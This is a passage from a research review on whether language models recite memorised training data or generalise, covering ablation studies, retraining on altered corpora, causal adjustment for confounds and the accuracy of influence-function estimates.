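A separate mechanism can determine whether a model gives a stored fact at all. When Claude acts as a chatbot, its features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude answered that it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it named a sport, apparently at random. This lends some support to Giordano and Razniewski's suspicion that GPT-5.4's empty lists reflected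 trained caution.

### Separating recitation from general ability

Circuit studies examine one prompt at a time. Another approach is to remove part of a network and see which abilities the network loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this to a version of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights.

Their method depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction, meaning in a particular combination. Small changes in certain directions ruin a memorised passage, but those directions differ from passage to passage. When the researchers averaged over many texts, the loss therefore rose little in those directions, while it still rose sharply in directions that many texts shared. They removed the directions with the smallest average rise from parts of three layers. They didn't need examples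 of memorised text to find these directions, though they used some to choose the layers.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation and logical reasoning depend largely on different parts of the network. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by about 20%.

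The edit impaired arithmetic more than recall of facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues say the model may have memorised sums, or may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. The second explanation fits the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the method can't show which is correct because it sorts directions by how widely the network uses them.

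Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, but fell by 78% on companies and their chief executives. This suggests that rarer facts depend on more specialised parts of the network. The researchers ordered the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model represented them linearly, which only approximates frequency. This result therefore isn't independent of the work on linear representations.

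*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how verbatim memorisation develops in the Pythia models. It compares memorised passages that occur more than five times in the corpus with those that occur five times or fewer. In both groups, the weight updates from training on a passage were unusually effective at lowering the model's loss on that passage. But training on the rest of the corpus kept pushing the weights away from what the model needed to reproduce the frequent passages, so those passages had to recur to stay memorised. There was little such interference with the rare passages.

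This helps explain why repetition usually matters for copying and why a few passages are memorized without it. How often a passage appears and how far it conflicts with everything else the model learns both affect whether the model memorizes it.

Eichin and colleagues stopped a model with 1 billion weights from reciting their sample by setting about one in 50,000 of its weights to zero. Its loss on other text hardly changed. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough. They take the result as confirmation that they had found the memories. It may only show that recitation needs those weights, not that the memories are stored there. Their own measurements showed that the training influences behind memorisation were spread across the network.

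If a mathematics question has leaked into a model's training data, the model can either recall the answer or work it out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen mathematics models after reinforcement learning. Altering a few middle layers strongly affected answers to leaked questions. On a test with no leaked questions, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever of these layers the researchers altered. The same model thus seems to answer some mathematics questions from memory and others by different means.

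According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's hidden states governs the interplay of reasoning and memorisation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that one direction can separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recall. However, this shows only that the two kinds of prompt can be told apart from the model's hidden states. A model could represent which kind of prompt it has received and still use a mixture of recall and calculation to answer it.

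### How much of the behaviour this explains

Intervention studies give some support for lookup, calculation and a pull towards common tokens, but they cover very little of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They call these cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism can occur but not how often.

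Their method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. In the study of opposites, one important interaction worked by changing which tokens the model attended to, and the traced circuit did not include it.

The other detailed results come mostly from models with 7 billion weights or fewer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a circuit for one token explains only one step of that process.

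## Whether frequency is the cause: retraining, tracing and controls

Most of the evidence that models do better on frequent material is correlational. Frequent items differ from rare ones in many other ways, and some of those differences would raise accuracy even if frequency had no effect.

### What else could produce a frequency effect

Models may do better on frequent items because those items are easier, as round numbers are in arithmetic, or because they are better described. A famous poet has biographies that state the birthplace in a plain sentence, while an obscure one may appear only in lists, so ten mentions of each aren't equivalent. The length of a name also matters, because a well-known city's name is often a single token, while a village's may be four. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right, it will name the city correctly 90% of the time and the village 66%.

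Choosing the more frequent answer can also give correct results when frequency correlates with the truth. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between a country's area and the number of times a corpus mentions it. A model with no information about area could therefore do well at picking the larger of two countries by always naming the one mentioned more often.

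Errors in counting mentions add noise. Searches for a name miss indirect mentions, and adding nicknames brings in passages about something else, since "Buffalo" can mean the football team or the city. When Gottesman and colleagues tested name searches like these, as few as 27% of the passages found were about the right entity.

Even a real effect of frequency would not prove that models retrieve patterns from their training data. Antoniades and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on all four tasks they tested when the corpus contained more of the relevant phrase pairs. They point out that more relevant text could also have improved the models' ability to generalise.

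### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 90% of questions about frequent items right and 60% of questions about rare ones. People have rated each question as easy or hard:

| Invented figures | Frequent items | Rare items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 66% | 54% |
| Share of questions that are easy | 75% | 15% |
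| Overall accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of easy and hard questions | 82% | 74% |

The overall gap of 30 points is enough to predict that the model will make more mistakes on rare items, but not to explain why. Matching the questions for difficulty shrinks the gap to 8 points, so most of it came from harder questions about rare items. Human-rated difficulty doesn't account for the remaining 8 points, but clearer descriptions or shorter names for common items might. The difficulty ratings need to come from people because another language model's ratings might themselves depend on how rare the items are.

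Researchers now duplicate the documents about the rare items and retrain the model, and its accuracy on the matched rare questions rises to 82%. If accuracy on the frequent items hasn't changed, and duplicating unrelated documents doesn't improve accuracy on the rare questions, the extra copies caused the improvement. That conclusion holds for this model and this number of copies.

If duplicating documents in the training data raises a model's accuracy, that still doesn't show that the model retrieves its answers, because the copies may have given it more practice with a procedure. Researchers could check by asking new questions that need the same procedure but whose answers aren't in the duplicated documents. If accuracy rises on those too, the model has learned more than a set of answers.

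### Matched items and crossed designs

Researchers can match comparisons without retraining a model. McCoy and colleagues matched tasks by comparing ciphers with different shifts, and Lehmann and colleagues balanced their comparisons so that the more famous entity was the correct answer only half the time.

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 models about the same facts in both directions, such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. All four relations they tested (siblings, spouses, twin towns and shared borders) are symmetric. In the most extreme pairs, one name occurs at least 100,000 times in Dolma, a public corpus, and the other at most 1,000 times. The models confirmed more facts when the frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant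 difference.

Both questions concern the same fact and the same two names, so neither the obscurity of the fact nor how often the names appear together can explain the difference. The order of the names in the corpus might explain it, as with the reversal curse, if texts about the Maradonas usually mention Diego first. He et al. also counted a fact as recognised if the model agreed with any of up to 36 versions of it, so a tendency to agree with sentences that open with a famous name would produce the same result.

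Where exact matches aren't available, researchers can adjust for confounds statistically. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew a diagram of what they assumed affects what, from facts in the world to the text of the corpus to a model's answer. They then applied a standard formula from causal inference:

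$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

Here $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ rather than just observing it, and $Z$ stands for the confounds. In the worked example, $Z$ is difficulty, and weighting each level by one half gives 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 66% = 82% for frequent items.

Elazar and colleagues used the method to test for shortcuts in 32 models. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born might name Chicago because the two names often appear together, ignoring the word "born". They found significant effects of such co-occurrences. The estimates may be wrong if the diagram omits a confound, because the formula can't adjust for it.

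### Retraining on an altered corpus

Changing the corpus and retraining is a more direct test. Kandpal and colleagues did this once by deleting the documents relevant to a set of facts, but training a whole model for each hypothesis takes a lot of compute. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs less compute because it repeats only a short stretch of training. They used the 1- and 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the corpus, its order and copies of the models saved during training.

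The group first chose test items. For facts, it took those that all earlier saved copies of a model had answered wrongly, but that one copy and all later ones up to a set point answered correctly. It then looked for matching documents in the text the model processed just before it learned the fact. For "Paris is the capital of France", these are documents that contain both "Paris" and "France".

The group then replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones and retrained the model from the previous saved copy, keeping everything else the same. They also repeated the training on the unaltered text for comparison, because even identical runs gave somewhat different results. The group attributes this variation to the way the work is spread across many processors.

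| Change to the text | Share of documents replaced | Effect on the chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that name both subject and answer | 0.5–4.7% | Accuracy falls, but stays 31 to 67 points above always giving the relation's commonest answer |
| Remove documents that name either one | 17–44% | The model doesn't learn the facts |
| Bring forward later documents that name both | 1.3–9.9% | Accuracy rises, but not to 100% |
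| Remove documents that share keywords with exam questions | 3.5–21% | Accuracy falls by 13 to 42 points |

Accuracy on the other facts barely changed in the first three experiments, so the replacements hadn't simply damaged the model. Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact, but removing it from one stretch of text often didn't prevent learning. The model may have partly learned the fact from earlier text, or by connecting information across documents. The group also searched only for exact names, so documents that used a nickname stayed in.

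The same method also worked for gender bias. The models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender fitted the stereotype of a profession. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced this bias in both models by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. The swap leaves almost everything else in the documents unchanged, which makes this a particularly clean test. But all these experiments cover a brief period early in training, so they don't show how much the same changes would affect a finished model.

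Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models to completion with and without the relevant text. They trained one pair on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appeared together at least ten times. For the second model, they removed the sentences that supported the facts the full model had learned, including sentences that mentioned only the subject or only the answer if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

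The net change is small because the gains and losses largely offset each other. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned, about two fifths of the first model's total, but it also got some new ones right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" from the text eliminated a competing answer to questions about other capitals, which allowed the second model to answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance probably contributed too, because they trained each model only once and with the text in a different order.

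More drastic removal has a clearer effect. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Carré and colleagues (2026) replaced about 87% of the names in a corpus with placeholders before training. The resulting models did little better than chance at answering factual questions from memory, whatever their size.

Researchers can also add text to a corpus. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at random into the training corpora of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Random insertion is the best protection against confounds, because the repeated passages aren't systematically easier or better written. Memorisation depended on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appeared once was easier to memorise in a corpus of 100 billion tokens than in one of 500 billion. Models could also forget inserted text that they stopped encountering,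 so a raw count is an incomplete measure of exposure.

### Following a skill through training

The effect of frequency can change as a model learns. Chan and colleagues studied this with questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but Brazil is about fifteen times as large, so a model that chooses the country mentioned more often will answer wrongly.

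Researchers trained language models with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with sentences comparing countries' areas. For each copy saved during training, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choices from how often each country had appeared so far, which country came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They then measured how much worse the predictions became without each factor.

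When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the text, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices at first, peaking after about 200 training steps. The order of the names then became the best predictor, and from about 2,500 steps the true areas became increasingly important. The model skipped the name-order phase when there were ten times as many comparison sentences. With a tenth as many, it never learned to compare areas and kept choosing by name order.

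To test whether uneven frequencies caused the first phase, the group selected training text that mentioned every country about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparisons sooner. The weakening is partly a result of the design, since a model can't favour the country mentioned more often if all are mentioned equally. The faster learning is more informative because it suggests that the usual imbalance slows learning, although choosing different documents also changed the subjects the text covered.

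The group found similar phases in OLMo 2 models trained on ordinary text alone. After 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-weight model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. This held in eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model wasn't just picking answers that tend to be right. It later learned to compare the true values for many of the tasks. For country areas, the 32-billion-weight model began to do this after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model after about a trillion, while the two smaller models never did.

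A frequency effect can therefore weaken as training continues, though it may not vanish. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

### Tracing an output to its documents

Retraining tests the effect of a chosen group of documents. Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of every document without retraining. For a training document $z$ and an answer $z'$, the usual formula is

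$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L(z)$, the gradient of the loss on the document, lists how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. If it resembles the gradient for the answer, a training step that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. Domingos's kernel makes a similar comparison. The Hessian matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction.

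In an invented network with two weights, the document's gradient is (2, 1), the answer's is (2, 3), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The score is 2 × 2 / 4 + 1 × 3 / 1 = 4. Without dividing by the curvature, it would be 7. The first weight counts for less because changing it would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the first such estimates for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Ruis, Mozes and colleagues then used the method to compare recall with reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two Cohere models, which had 7 and 35 billion weights. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points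 or simple equations. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents, which contained about 2.5 billion tokens.

| Finding | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7-billion-weight model | 55% of questions | Two questions |
| The same, 35-billion-weight model | 30% of questions | None |
| A document's influence on different questions | Mostly unrelated | Similar for many questions of the same type |
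| Influence of individual documents | Usually stronger | Usually weaker |

For the slope questions, the most influential documents often explained how to calculate a slope, with code or a formula. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents, so similar wording can't explain the pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many examples and weren't retrieving answers.

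The missing answers are weaker evidence than the shared documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the group searched part of the sample and found lower-ranked documents that answered at least one step. The model apparently didn't depend on these answers. For slopes and equations, the group found answers to only three steps in the same search, so the top documents may have lacked answers because the sample contained few.

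Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might also depend on rare documents outside the sample, but they think this is unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers.

If they are right, the number of texts that demonstrate the method should matter more for these tasks than how often an answer occurs, as McCoy and colleagues suggested for ciphers. Counting answers would then be the wrong way to measure frequency.

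### How accurate are influence estimates?

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neither is usually true of a language model. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Ruis and colleagues checked their method against retraining, but on the smaller scale of fine-tuning. Removing the highest-scoring documents lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

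Influence methods have done badly in other tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on harmless examples mixed with a few harmful ones, which made the models comply with harmful requests. They then used influence methods to look for the examples responsible. When 8% of the examples were harmful, three methods identified them with 0.1% to 7.3% accuracy for a Llama model, no better than guessing. Simply comparing the model's hidden states achieved 98%. The influence methods did work well on a set of arithmetic problems, so their reliability seems to depend on the task.

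Sindlinger and colleagues tested the methods on facts their models had learned only when the training data included the supporting text. Of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 19% mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The group attributes their high ranking partly to how it scaled the scores.

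Nadkarni and colleagues found by retraining that a model stopped learning a fact only when they removed the documents naming either the subject or the answer. Sentences about Paris that never mention France may well help a model learn which country Paris is the capital of, so the sentences with only one name are not necessarily errors.

A document can influence an answer without stating it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that keyword search was better than their influence method at finding documents that state a fact. They also found that the most influential documents became more likely to state the fact as models improved.

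Retraining is an imperfect standard for judging influence estimates, because the measured effect of leaving out one document varies by chance from one training run to another (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). But chance may not explain all the disagreement between the estimates and retraining results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing documents or changing their weight. The estimates are more trustworthy for broad patterns, such as the contrast between facts and mathematics, than for tracing an answer to a particular document.

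### Secret corpora and larger models

The training data of the leading chatbots is secret, so outsiders can't count what it contains, retrain the models with documents removed, or calculate how much particular documents influence the outputs. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because several of them worked there.

Outsiders can still compare matched questions, using the model's answers and a public corpus as a substitute source of frequencies. He and colleagues used counts from Dolma for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose training corpora are undisclosed. This is reasonable for large differences in frequency, since Diego Maradona is surely mentioned far more often than Raul in any big collection of web text. It is much less reliable for small differences, or for subjects on which a company has bought or generated extra text. Although a matched comparison can rule out particular confounds,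 it can't show what would happen if the frequencies changed.

Small open models can show whether frequency is the cause, but their results don't always apply to larger ones. If Chan and colleagues had tested only models with up to 7 billion weights, they might have concluded that OLMo 2 models can't learn to compare countries by area. Grosse and colleagues also found that patterns of influence vary with model size, and they were unsure how far their results applied to the full-sized assistant whose answers they had studied. The direction of a frequency effect is more likely than its strength to hold in larger models. The *Hubble* results imply that a hundred mentions have less effect in a larger corpus, so counts don't carry over well either.

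These experiments mostly change the pretraining text and test the model soon afterwards. Commercial reasoning models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison harder still because it could remove a frequency effect from mathematics but leave it intact for obscure facts. To test this, a developer would have to pretrain two models on text that differs only in how often chosen material appears, then give both the same later training.
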